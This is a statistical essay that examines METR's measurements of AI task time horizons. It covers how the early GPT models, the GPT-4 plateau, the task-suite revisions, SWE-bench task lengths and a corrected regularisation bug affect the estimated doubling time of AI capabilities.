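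If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, taking out the lucky guesses would lower GPT-2's score from 40% to between 26% and 31%, and GPT-3's from 65% to between 57% and 60%. With the same steepness of 0.78, GPT-2's horizon would shrink by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3 and GPT-3's by 1.3 to 1.6. The doubling time would be 9 to 15 days shorter. This correction is crude, but it suggests that guessing alone could affect the doubling time about as much as the factor-of-two error in GPT-2's horizon.

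METR also had the models answer just a single question on each SWAA task, after a simple prompt with a few worked examples, whereas on the longer tasks they had to act as agents, running commands and reacting to the results. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that tasks of under a minute test knowledge a software engineer needs but don't require agency. An old model that knows which file is a shell script gets credit for it on SWAA. A later model can know everything it needs for an HCAST task and still fail because it mishandles its tools. This makes the early horizons look long compared with the later ones.

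The timing of SWAA tasks has the opposite effect. SWAA times exclude general instructions, but HCAST times include a lot of this kind of overhead. When METR staff watched recordings of people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they found that reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer often took a quarter to three quarters of the time. Adding just five seconds of overhead to each SWAA task would roughly triple GPT-2's horizon, from 2.4 to about 7.4 seconds, and raise the doubling time from 197 to 220 days. On a logarithmic scale, the same five seconds would make no visible difference to any model released since 2023.

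The two sets of tasks barely overlap in length, which makes it hard to settle how they compare. SWAA tasks are concentrated between 2 and 15 seconds, while HCAST tasks mainly take more than four minutes. Models' success rates drop abruptly at the boundary between the two sets. This could mean that HCAST tasks are harder for models than their length suggests, or that SWAA tasks are easier. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the gap limits their ability to measure horizons that fall within it.

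GPT-3.5 passes nearly every SWAA task and almost no HCAST tasks, so its success rate must drop at some task length between the two, but there are few tasks in that range to show where. A horizon of 20 seconds or two minutes might fit its scores almost as well as 36 seconds. Its release date gives it much less influence on the fitted line than GPT-2 or GPT-3 has, and those alternatives would put the doubling time at 194 and 203 days, respectively.

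The stitched series keeps the TH1 horizons of the three oldest models, although the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57% when METR moved to TH1.1. If the three older horizons had also fallen by 35%, the doubling time would be 185 days instead of 197. If they had fallen by 57%, it would be 175 days.

They would probably have lost less. All 73 tasks that METR added came from HCAST, and SWAA still has 66 tasks, so the questions that determine the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 are largely the same as before. GPT-3.5's horizon is more likely to change, since new or revised tasks of a few minutes could shift the point where its curve falls. Leaving the old models' horizons unchanged is therefore defensible, but the stitched series then changes task suite between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which is also where it passes from one-step questions to agent tasks.

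### Predicting the early models from the later ones

METR's comparison of the recent trend with the full one also tests whether the early and recent horizons fit a single trend. Kwa and colleagues call this retrodiction, which means using later data to predict earlier data. The line through the recent models does not depend on SWAA, so the early horizons are a fairly independent check on that line.

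In the first version of the paper, the recent models gave a doubling time of 191 days, compared with 212 for the full series. This is an 11% difference in growth rate, and the paper concluded that the recent trend predicts the earlier one well. In the current version, the doubling times are 172 and 207 days, a 20% difference in growth rate, and the paper says that the recent trend may be faster. Another part of the current version still describes the two trends as agreeing.

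The recent-model fit in the current version includes o3, which OpenAI released a month after the first version appeared. Comparing the two versions doesn't isolate o3's effect from that of other revisions, but the recent-model fit depends on few releases.

The order in which METR did the work makes the test stronger evidence. METR first found an exploratory trend on the longer tasks, then wrote the SWAA tasks without running any models on them, and only then scored the early models. If a second on SWAA were worth a thousand times less than a second on HCAST, extending the trend backward would have missed the early scores by a wide margin, so the result is evidence against an error of that size.

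This test is much weaker evidence against smaller errors, because a line fitted to a short period becomes very uncertain when extended so far back. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time in the fit since 2023 on TH1 is 129 to 211 days. GPT-2 came out about 2,100 days before the middle of the releases in that fit. When the line is pivoted around that midpoint, the two ends of the interval give horizons for GPT-2 that differ by a factor of roughly 85. The test would therefore pass even if GPT-2's measured horizon were wrong by a factor of five.

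The test also checks both whether growth was steady and whether the two sets of tasks share a common scale. A match could mean that both assumptions are true or that two errors cancel out. For example, growth may have sped up while METR's tight timing of the short tasks made the early horizons too short, which would hide part of the speedup.

A mismatch between the lines doesn't show which assumption failed. The mismatch is larger on the stitched series than in the paper, with growth since 2023 about 50% faster than the full fit. Most of the increase comes from the move to TH1.1, which lowered the horizons of the GPT-4 versions and raised those of later models, while the early models kept their old values. Newer models are not the main reason, since the difference was still only 18% on TH1 with releases up to November 2025.

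Errors in the early horizons might explain the larger mismatch by themselves, but a real speed-up in progress is at least as plausible. GPT-2's horizon is about 90 times above the line through the stitched releases since 2023. It is still about ten times above if the doubling time is 161 days, the slow end of METR's interval for that period. Guessing and sampling error could each account for a factor of about two. To explain the rest, SWAA tasks would have to be much easier for models than HCAST tasks of the same length would be, if such short HCAST tasks existed. This is possible, given the jump at the boundary.

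### The case for dropping them

Some critics of the trend would exclude GPT-2 and GPT-3, arguing that they belong to a different era. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, far less money and effort went into language models, and several large developers were not yet racing each other. The first three points in the series, all from one company, span more than three years, while the next eleven fall within 33 months.

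GPT-2 and GPT-3 were trained to continue a text, while the later models were also trained to follow instructions and, more recently, to reason at length and use tools. Kwa and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents could explain faster growth since 2024. If so, estimates of how fast horizons are growing now should not rely mainly on models built before that kind of training.

The line fits somewhat better without the early models. A typical release is off the line by a factor of 2.1 in the fit to all 14 releases, and by a factor of 1.7 in the fit to only the 11 releases since 2023.

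However, a change of era is hard to use consistently as a reason for removing data. GPT-3.5 also came out before ChatGPT, so by the critics' argument it should be removed too. Removing GPT-2 and GPT-3 gives a doubling time of 147 days, and removing GPT-3.5 as well shortens it to 130 days. One could just as well start a new era with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in September 2024. Nearly every record in the series involved some change in how developers build models. The interesting claim behind the long trend is that the horizon kept growing at a similar rate despite those changes, and testing that claim requires the models that came before them.

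The industry changed in 2022, but the computing power used in training was already growing in GPT-2's day and kept growing afterwards. Kwa and colleagues cite estimates that it has been doubling every 6 to 10 months. If this growth drives much of the growth in horizons, it is less surprising that one trend runs through both periods.

Dropping the three oldest models also makes the estimated slope less precise. Its standard error rises from about 8% of the slope to about 11%, even though the remaining points lie closer to their line. Dropping them is reasonable despite this moderate loss of precision if growth really did change, but it wastes good data if growth didn't change. Analysts may also be tempted to decide whether to drop them after looking at the plot, when they already know that doing so will give faster growth.

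The better argument for leaving out GPT-2 and GPT-3 is that their measurements are doubtful. METR tested them on different tasks, timed people differently, and has no shared tasks that could link their scores to those of later models. This argument doesn't depend on whether the industry changed or where one era ends and another begins, and it applies only partly to GPT-3.5.

How much weight to give the GPT-2 and GPT-3 horizons depends on the question. They are needed to estimate the average growth rate since 2019, because no other measurements show where the growth began. They serve this purpose fairly well, since an error of a factor of two is small compared with the 8,000-fold growth that followed. They are a poor guide to the current rate, and a forecast that starts from today's models has little reason to base its slope on two scores on one-step questions. If GPT-3.5 is dropped along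 with GPT-2 and GPT-3, the oldest remaining point is the first GPT-4, which then has about half the maximum leverage a single point can have.

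## What does GPT-4 do to the slope?

OpenAI's GPT-4 appears twice in METR's trend, as the original March 2023 release and the updated November 2023 version. In the fit since 2019, both lie fairly near the average release date, so they have little effect on the slope. METR also publishes a fit that starts in 2023, where the March version is the first point and has a leverage of 0.49, up from 0.08 in the longer fit.

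### The first point of the 2023 fit

The fit from 2023 has 11 releases, and their average date is 1 October 2024. The March version of GPT-4 came out 567 days before that, and this gap accounts for 0.40 of its leverage. The next table repeats the leave-one-out calculation for this shorter window. With all 11 releases included, the doubling time is 130 days.

| Release | Leverage | Measured horizon compared with the line | Doubling time without it |
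|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.49 | 2.7 times higher | 103 days |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 0.23 | 1.3 times lower | 133 days |
| GPT-4o | 0.12 | 2.5 times lower | 134 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | 0.10 | 1.4 times lower | 131 days |
| o1-preview | 0.09 | 1.3 times lower | 130 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 0.09 | 1.5 times lower | 129 days |
| o1 | 0.10 | on the line | 130 days |
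| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.12 | on the line | 130 days |
| o3 | 0.14 | 1.6 times higher | 133 days |
| GPT-5 | 0.21 | 1.5 times higher | 135 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.31 | 1.3 times higher | 134 days |

Leaving out the first GPT-4 shortens the doubling time by 27 days, to 103 days. This is just below METR's 95% interval for this window, 107 to 161 days. Leaving out any other release, including Claude Opus 4.5, the newest and by far the strongest model in the series, changes the doubling time by no more than about five days.

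A single release can matter so much because the fitted slope is a weighted average of the slopes of the lines joining each model to the centre of the data. In this window the centre is at 1 October 2024 and 27 minutes. The line to the first GPT-4, released in March, has a doubling time of 193 days and 40% of the weight, while the line to the November version has a doubling time of 114 days and 14% of the weight. The two models have almost the same horizon, but the November version came eight months later, so the March version flattens the trend and the November version steepens it slightly.

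An error in Claude Opus 4.5's horizon could also move the line a good deal. Doubling that horizon would shorten the doubling time to 121 days, and halving it would lengthen the doubling time to 139 days. For the first GPT-4, doubling the horizon would give 143 days and halving it would give 119. Removing Claude Opus 4.5 has little effect mainly because it happens to lie close to the line through the other ten models.

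METR's 95% interval for the first GPT-4's time horizon runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. If we change only that value, the low end gives a doubling time of 117 days and the high end gives 142, a difference of about a fifth in the estimated growth rate. This somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty, because the errors of different models are correlated.

The window's starting year is a matter of convenience. Starting it in April 2023 instead of January would drop one release and give a doubling time of 103 days. Starting it in 2024 drops both versions of GPT-4, and the same calculation on the nine remaining releases gives 94 days, while METR publishes 89 days for that window.

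### Fourteen months at three to five minutes

The first GPT-4 lies above the fitted line because time horizons grew little for a while after its release. The table divides the stitched series into four spans and gives a doubling time for each, calculated from its end points alone.

| Span | Days | Doublings | Days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 | 1,125 | 3.9 | 287 |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 364 | 2.5 | 144 |
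| GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4o | 426 | 0.5 | 828 |
| GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 | 560 | 6.0 | 93 |

Rates calculated from two points are crude, and the second row also crosses from TH1 to TH1.1. But GPT-4 clearly comes at the end of a fast rise and the start of a near-standstill. A fit that starts at GPT-4 includes the whole standstill and none of the rise.

The standstill appears in more than one measurement. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, two spring 2024 releases that METR left out of the fit, also have horizons of three to four minutes on TH1.1. The raw scores are similarly flat. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the first GPT-4 passes 23% of HCAST attempts, the November version 30%, Claude 3 Opus 25%, GPT-4 Turbo 23% and GPT-4o 30%. Scores then rise quickly, to 38% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, 54% for o1 in December and 65% for o3 in April 2025.

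The change seems to be partly in how the models behave as agents. Kwa and colleagues read a random sample of failed runs and sorted them by cause. In 12 of 31 failures, the November version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed. o1 did so in only 2 of 32, even though its failures came on harder tasks. An agent that gets stuck on its first error will fail tasks of many lengths, and its horizon can rise quickly once it stops doing this.

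Differences in how much work METR put into each model may also have contributed. Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks each on improving the performance of o1 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ran the other models with the same agent software and at most minor changes. If similar work would have improved the GPT-4 versions' results, their measured horizons are too short compared with those of later models, and the slope since 2023 is too steep.

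The later speed-up looks much larger if we count the standstill as part of the earlier period. If we split the series at the first GPT-4, the doubling time calculated from the end points falls from 231 days to 151, so growth becomes about one and a half times as fast. If we split it at GPT-4o, the doubling time falls from 275 days to 93, so growth becomes about three times as fast. Epoch AI estimates that growth in METR's series sped up by 40% in October 2024, and that growth in Epoch's own capabilities index sped up by 90% in April 2024.

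The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* points out that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet was obviously more capable. It concludes that the measurements can't show the trend over short periods. That is right about the growth rate, since a few points with wide intervals can't determine a slope over one year. However, the ranking of the two models is more certain than the overlap suggests, because much of the error is common to both and Sonnet passed clearly more of its HCAST attempts.

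### How the new task suite changed the slope

The standstill is more pronounced on TH1.1 than on TH1, where the horizon still rose from 5.4 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 9.2 minutes for GPT-4o.

When METR revised the suite, it removed 15 tasks and added 73. Of the 155 tasks it kept, it changed 53, rewriting the task, correcting the human time, or both. It also moved from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. The horizons of both GPT-4 versions fell, those of the newest models rose, and the doubling time since 2023 went from 165 to 131 days. METR describes this as 20% more rapid progress. More exactly, the doubling time is 21% shorter, so the growth rate is 26% higher.

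The two fits use slightly different sets of models, because METR didn't re-run Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on TH1.1. This makes little difference, because the 11 releases common to both fits give a doubling time of 164 days on TH1, one day less than METR's figure for all 14.

With the models held fixed, the change in slope divides exactly into a contribution from each release:

$$\Delta b = \sum_i \frac{(x_i-\bar{x})\,\Delta \log h_i}{S_{xx}}$$

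Here $\Delta \log h_i$ is the change in a model's log horizon between the suites. A release raises the slope if it came out before the average date and its horizon fell, or came out after that date and its horizon rose.

| Release | Change in horizon | Share of the change in slope |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | −35% | 27% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | −57% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | −46% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | −41% | 6% |
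| o3 | +29% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | +55% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +11% | 5% |
| The other four together | – | about 0% |

The two versions of GPT-4 account for 59% of the change. If METR had revised only those two horizons, the doubling time would have fallen from 164 to 142 days. Revising only the other models' horizons would have reduced it to 148 days. The November version contributes more than the March version, despite its lower leverage, because its horizon fell much further.

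The same breakdown explains why the doubling time since 2019 hardly changed. The average date in that fit is November 2023, so revising the two GPT-4 horizons shortens the doubling time by less than a day. The 2024 releases come after the average date in this fit, so their lower horizons lengthen the doubling time by about four days, while the higher horizons of the 2025 releases shorten it by about four. The long trend is nearly the same on both suites because these changes happened to cancel, so the close match is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears.

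METR thinks the new task suite is better overall than the old one, since many of the tasks it changed or removed were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. It also thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so that the two suites measure slightly different trends. METR reports that the new horizon estimates generally lie within the old intervals, but the new estimate for the November version of GPT-4 is 3.6 minutes, below its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. This shift is larger than it looks, because the old intervals cover the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks, and METR kept most of the old ones.

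The evaluation software may also have contributed to the changes. METR attributes only a small share of them to it, and the effect is small in most of its comparisons. The effect was larger for GPT-4o on the old tasks, where its horizon was 9.2 minutes with Vivaria and 6.0 with Inspect, and METR found a statistically significant drop in its scores. On the new tasks, its horizon was 6 minutes with Vivaria and 5 with Inspect.

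METR ran the March version of GPT-4 on the new tasks with the old software, Vivaria, before OpenAI withdrew the model, so the change of software can't have caused the 35% fall in its horizon. METR lists two exceptions to the switch to Inspect, and the November version isn't one of them, which implies that it ran on Inspect. If it lost as much from the switch as GPT-4o did on the new tasks, its horizon with Vivaria would have been about 4.3 minutes. The plateau would then be slightly less flat, but the doubling time since 2023 would be only two days longer.

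METR's March 2026 correction could also have changed the estimated horizons of the GPT-4 versions. METR notes that the mistaken penalty tended to make weak models' horizons too short and affected mid-strength models less. If the correction raised both GPT-4 horizons by 10%, the doubling time since 2023 would lengthen from 130 to 132 days, not counting any reduction in the newest models' horizons.

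Some readers outside METR took the revision as news about AI progress. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* calls the faster estimates the most relevant part of the update and says they confirm an earlier suspicion of a speed-up since 2024. A fit that starts in 2024 excludes the GPT-4 versions, so revising their estimates doesn't undermine that claim. The drop from 165 to 131 days is much weaker support for it, because METR re-measured existing models without adding newer ones, and more than half of the drop comes from lower estimates for two models from 2023.

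### Where longer tasks are hardly harder

METR's method assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) by reanalysing METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 models, ending with Claude Mythos Preview. They found that the assumption fails in the range where GPT-4 lies.

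As their baseline they used a version of METR's logistic curve in which all models have the same steepness. METR had already found that this version predicts results on unseen task families better than its standard method does. Nguyen and Fithian then replaced the logarithm of task length with a flexible function of it:

$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta\,f(\log_2 t)$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that model $j$ completes a task of length $t$. $\alpha_j$ measures the model's ability, and $f$ converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's method amounts to making $f$ a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve built from several pieces, and required only that longer tasks never become easier. Their models all share one $f$, whereas METR had tried a separate spline for each model and found that those did not beat the baseline.

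Their second statistical model comes from item-response theory, which test designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together. Each task gets its own difficulty:

$$\theta_i = f(\log_2 T_i) + \xi_{F(i)} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $T_i$ is the human time for task $i$, $\xi_{F(i)}$ is a deviation shared by all tasks in its family, and $\varepsilon_i$ is a deviation specific to the task. Two tasks that each take people an hour can therefore differ in difficulty. The statistical model also allows for repeated attempts at a task tending to end the same way. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts by one AI model at one task would be all passes or all failures, but 83% are.

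The fitted $f$ is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Nguyen and Fithian write that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

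If $f$ were completely flat in that range, a model would have the same chance of success on two-minute and half-hour tasks. Raising that chance from 49% to 51% would move the model's 50% horizon from below two minutes to above 30 minutes, an increase of almost four doublings. The real curve isn't completely flat, but a horizon in this range is still sensitive to small differences in performance.

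Six of the 11 releases in the fit since 2023 have TH1.1 horizons in this range, from the first GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes to the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 20 minutes. The growth between those two models accounts for 2.5 of the 6.5 doublings from the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. So more than a third of the measured growth since 2023 happened in a range where, on this analysis, doubling the horizon takes unusually little improvement.

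The evidence for the new curves is good overall. Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, and both of their statistical models had better average scores than the baseline on all 12. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the methods differ little for the strongest ones. But for most individual AI models, the improvement is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

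They also take METR's human times as given, and the flat range may come partly from those times. People spend much of their time on METR's short agent tasks reading instructions, so two tasks could differ in human time mainly because one had longer instructions. The flat range also begins about where the suite moves from one-step questions to agent tasks. A model that mishandles its tools would struggle with all the shorter agent tasks, so better tool use might let a model pass many of them at once.

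None of this overturns the trend. Nguyen and Fithian use release dates only for plotting, and they write that the exponential growth is "entirely empirical and we do not challenge it here". Their ability scores $\alpha_j$, after rescaling, match METR's published horizons almost exactly ($R^2 = 0.996$), and more closely than their own horizon estimates do. So METR's point for GPT-4 is a good summary of its performance on the whole suite, and progress on the suite did stall in 2023 and 2024. But the conversion of performance into minutes is doubtful.

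The revisions matter for the slope if we treat the horizons as literal measurements in minutes. Some revised horizons for GPT-4-era models fall outside METR's 95% intervals. In the fit since 2023, each factor of two in the first GPT-4's horizon changes the doubling time by 11 to 13 days, and revising the horizons of the November version and GPT-4o would also change it. In the fit since 2019, the same change to the first GPT-4's horizon changes the doubling time by only about a day.

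### The same models on SWE-bench Verified

GPT-4 has a very different horizon on a second set of tasks, SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark consists of real problems from large open-source software projects such as matplotlib and django, filtered so that a program can check the solutions. Kwa and colleagues applied their own method to published results for six models on this benchmark.

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks (TH1) | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
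|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.56 min | 1.18 min |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.42 min | 0.83 min |
| GPT-4o | 9.17 min | 5.96 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | 18.22 min | 5.91 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 28.98 min | 16.88 min |
| o1 | 39.21 min | 51.21 min |

Horizons on SWE-bench double about every 70 days. On METR's tasks, the paper gives a doubling time of 143 days for the 2024 models, and a fit to the same six models gives 155 days. The strongest models have similar horizons on both sets of tasks, and the differences are mostly among the weakest models. GPT-4's horizon is about seven times longer on METR's tasks than on SWE-bench, while o1's is slightly shorter.

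Kwa and colleagues attribute the difference to the task lengths, which in SWE-bench are based on estimates rather than measured human times. Annotators sorted the problems into four groups, from "less than 15 minutes" to "more than four hours", by how long they thought an engineer would need after a few hours of getting to know the code. The paper assigns each group a single length, which is 3.9 minutes for the easiest one. GPT-4's time horizon of 1.18 minutes is therefore an extrapolation to tasks shorter than any in the data.

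To check these lengths, METR had contractors do four problems from the easiest group. The problems took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 32.9 minutes, which is more than eight times the assumed length. Two problems from the one-to-four-hour group took 132 minutes on average, close to the assumed 120. If the annotators underestimated only the easy problems, the weak models' horizons are much too short and the strong models' are about right, so the trend is too steep.

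Six timed problems are slim evidence for such a large correction, but another small experiment in the paper supports it. METR gave models and contractors real issues from one of its own code repositories. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the repository's maintainers, and the models' success rates matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. One issue took a maintainer under five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes, and the models failed it in all of about 30 attempts. So an estimate of how long a task takes someone who knows the code can greatly understate how hard it is for a newcomer, human or AI.

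The two lowest horizons, those of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are enough to account for the whole difference in growth rates between SWE-bench and METR's tasks. If we replace their SWE-bench horizons with their horizons from METR's tasks and keep the SWE-bench values for the other four models, the doubling time rises from 70 days to 165, slightly longer than on METR's tasks. This mixes two scales, so the 165 days isn't a proper estimate.

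## How far do the newest models move the slope?

METR has in effect published its long-run doubling time with and without o3. The first version of Kwa and colleagues' paper ended at Claude 3.7 Sonnet and gave 212 days. The current version adds o3 and gives 207. A few other details also changed, but o3 alone seems to explain the difference. A fit to the TH1 horizons up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet also gives 212 days. Adding o3 gives 206 days with the paper's 110-minute horizon for that model, or 208 with the 94 minutes METR gave later.

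Adding o3 has a much larger effect when the fit covers a shorter period. In a fit to the TH1 horizons since 2023, it shortens the doubling time from 210 days to between 184 and 189 days.

### What the p-value for o3 tests

Kwa and colleagues report a p-value of 0.006 for o3. This means that if o3 belonged to the same straight-line trend as the models before it, a model would land at least as far above the line as o3 did only about six times in a thousand. It doesn't mean that the trend has a 0.6% chance of being unchanged. The test also measures only how far o3 is above the line, and one high point can't show that the slope has changed. Kwa and colleagues list a formal test for a change of slope in 2024 as future work.

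As a simple version of the test, we can fit a line to the TH1 values for the 11 earlier releases, which predicts 48 minutes for o3's release date. At 110 minutes, o3 is 1.2 doublings above the line, while the earlier releases are typically about half a doubling away from it. Allowing for uncertainty in the line, the probability of a model being at least this far above it is about 0.03, or 0.06 counting deviations in both directions. The published value is several times smaller, so it presumably comes from a different kind of test, perhaps one that resamples the tasks. Resampling would test whether o3 could have been on the line with a different set of tasks, but not whether models ordinarily scatter this much around a trend.

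Much of o3's jump probably came from very few tasks. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, the success rate rose from 58% to 65% on HCAST, but from 4% to 40% on RE-Bench, which contributes only seven tasks to TH1.

Later models make it unlikely that o3 was a fluke. The line that predicted 48 minutes for o3 gives 70 minutes for GPT-5 and 99 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR measured 138 and 289 minutes on the same suite.

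### Where the tasks run out

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually passes and some that it usually fails. For the strongest models, few tasks of the second kind remain. When METR (2026) released TH1.1, it raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which lowered the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR has measured human times for only five of the 31, and none is longer than about 30 hours.

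Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is near the limit of what METR's task suite can measure. METR puts its 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a steepness β of about 0.6. On that curve the model would still pass 37% of attempts at a 30-hour task, so the suite contains no tasks on which METR would expect it to fail almost every time. The data therefore provide little evidence about how the curve falls for longer tasks.

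The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. METR compared different people's times on the same task, and compared researchers' estimates with measured times. It found that about 80% of individual times lie within a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and about 80% of the estimates lie within a factor of four. Averaging several people's times reduces the error, but most long tasks have only a researcher's estimate.

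Because of errors of this kind, the tasks with the longest estimates are shorter on average than those estimates. If METR sorts tasks by estimated length, the longest group will contain some that really are long and others whose length it overestimated. Tasks that it underestimated by as much would offset these, but they will have dropped into a lower group. A model that passes half of the longest group therefore gets too long a horizon.

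As a partial check, METR relabelled every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. The horizons of recent models fell by 10% to 15%, but some stayed above eight hours, so a few large overestimates of task length can't explain them. However, a horizon above eight hours on the relabelled data is an extrapolation, because none of the tasks is longer than eight hours.

### The penalty on steep curves

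The mistaken penalty on large values of $\beta$, which METR removed on 3 March 2026, made the newest horizons longer still. METR had been choosing each model's $h$ and $\beta$ to maximise

$$C\cdot \log L(h,\beta) - \beta^2, \qquad C=10$$

Here $\log L$ is the weighted log-likelihood of the observed passes and failures, and $\beta^2$ is the penalty. Statisticians often add such a penalty, called regularisation, to avoid fitting noise, but METR had no good reason to pull the steepness towards zero. The corrected code sets $C$ to 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter.

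A curve that is too shallow makes a strong model's time horizon too long and a weak model's too short. A strong model can easily do most tasks in the suite, so the data fix its curve at success rates above 50%. From there, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. A weak model fails most tasks, so the data fix its curve below 50%, and a shallower curve reaches 50% only at a shorter task length.

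A small change in β can change a model's 50% horizon by hours. If a model passes 80% of its attempts at 70-minute tasks, its 50% horizon is about 12 hours with a β of 0.6 and about eight and a half hours with a β of 0.7.

The penalty therefore made the fitted trend too steep. Horizons published before the correction also can't be compared directly with those published after it. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, has a horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes, published in February 2026 before the correction. Claude Opus 4.6, released 56 days after GPT-5.2, has a corrected horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Comparing these two values gives a doubling time of 64 days. If the correction lowered GPT-5.2's horizon by the full 20%, the doubling time would be 47 days. Comparing an uncorrected value for Claude Opus 4.6 with a corrected one for an earlier model would instead make growth look too fast.

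### Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, or 9, or 7

The estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 remained uncertain even with the mistake corrected. METR tried several other reasonable ways to analyse the same results, and most of them gave a shorter horizon.

In one test, METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

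The reason is that a logistic curve gives careless failures on very short tasks a very low probability. For a model with a 12-hour horizon and a β of 0.9, the chance of failing a 30-second task is about 1 in 700, so even a few such failures are strong evidence against so steep a curve. With a β of 0.6 the chance is 1 in 80, so the failures pull the fit toward this shallower curve. The shallower curve crosses 50% at much longer tasks, which means a few failures on trivial tasks can add hours to the horizon. METR found a substantial effect only for Claude Opus 4.6, probably because its horizon was the closest to the upper end of the suite's task lengths.

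Nguyen and Fithian's baseline avoids much of this problem by forcing all models to share one steepness, and it gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes.

METR also checked whether models did better on tasks that anyone can look up. Of the 228 tasks, 34 are public, including all five RE-Bench tasks. Excluding the public tasks changes most models' horizons by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Four RE-Bench tasks account for almost all the drop. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its attempts at them, while Claude Opus 4.6 passed 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%.

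The available evidence doesn't suggest that the model had seen the answers. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. The model also does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. METR's explanation is that a few tasks can move a horizon this much by themselves, which is a more general problem than contamination would be.

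METR can't remove the noise in task lengths, so it used a method called SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate) to estimate the horizon without it. METR made 200 copies of the data at each of several levels of extra noise, recomputed the horizon for each copy, fitted a curve to the results, and extended the curve back to zero noise. Adding noise tends to lengthen Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, so the corrected estimates are shorter, at 7 hours 38 minutes on the full suite and 5 hours 20 minutes on the private tasks.

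METR warns against relying on these adjusted values. When it added about as much noise as the data already contain, the horizon rose by anywhere from 0% to 150%. It can't rule out any correction from 0% to 60% for frontier models.

To see how these choices affect the slope, we can add GPT-5.2 (released 11 December 2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (released 5 February 2026) to the stitched series. In the next table, only the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 changes.

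| How Claude Opus 4.6 is analysed | 50% horizon | Doubling time since 2019 | Doubling time since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 11 h 59 min | 185 days | 96 days |
| All tasks under 15 minutes passed | about 9 h | 186 days | 99 days |
| Same steepness for all models | about 8 h 20 min | 186 days | 99 days |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 187 days | 100 days |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 187 days | 101 days |
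| Private tasks, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | 189 days | 104 days |

The horizon in the last row is less than half the published one, yet the doubling time since 2019 is only four days longer. The doubling time since 2024 is eight days longer, about 8%. With the last row's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, Claude Opus 4.6 would rank below GPT-5.2 and would not count as a frontier release, unless the same adjustments lowered GPT-5.2 too.

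Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, would also count as a record, with a time horizon of 3 hours 57 minutes. These fits exclude it because METR measured it on TH1.1 only after the January comparison. Including it would change the doubling times by no more than about two days.

### Past 16 hours

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, and warned that its current task suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview is "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

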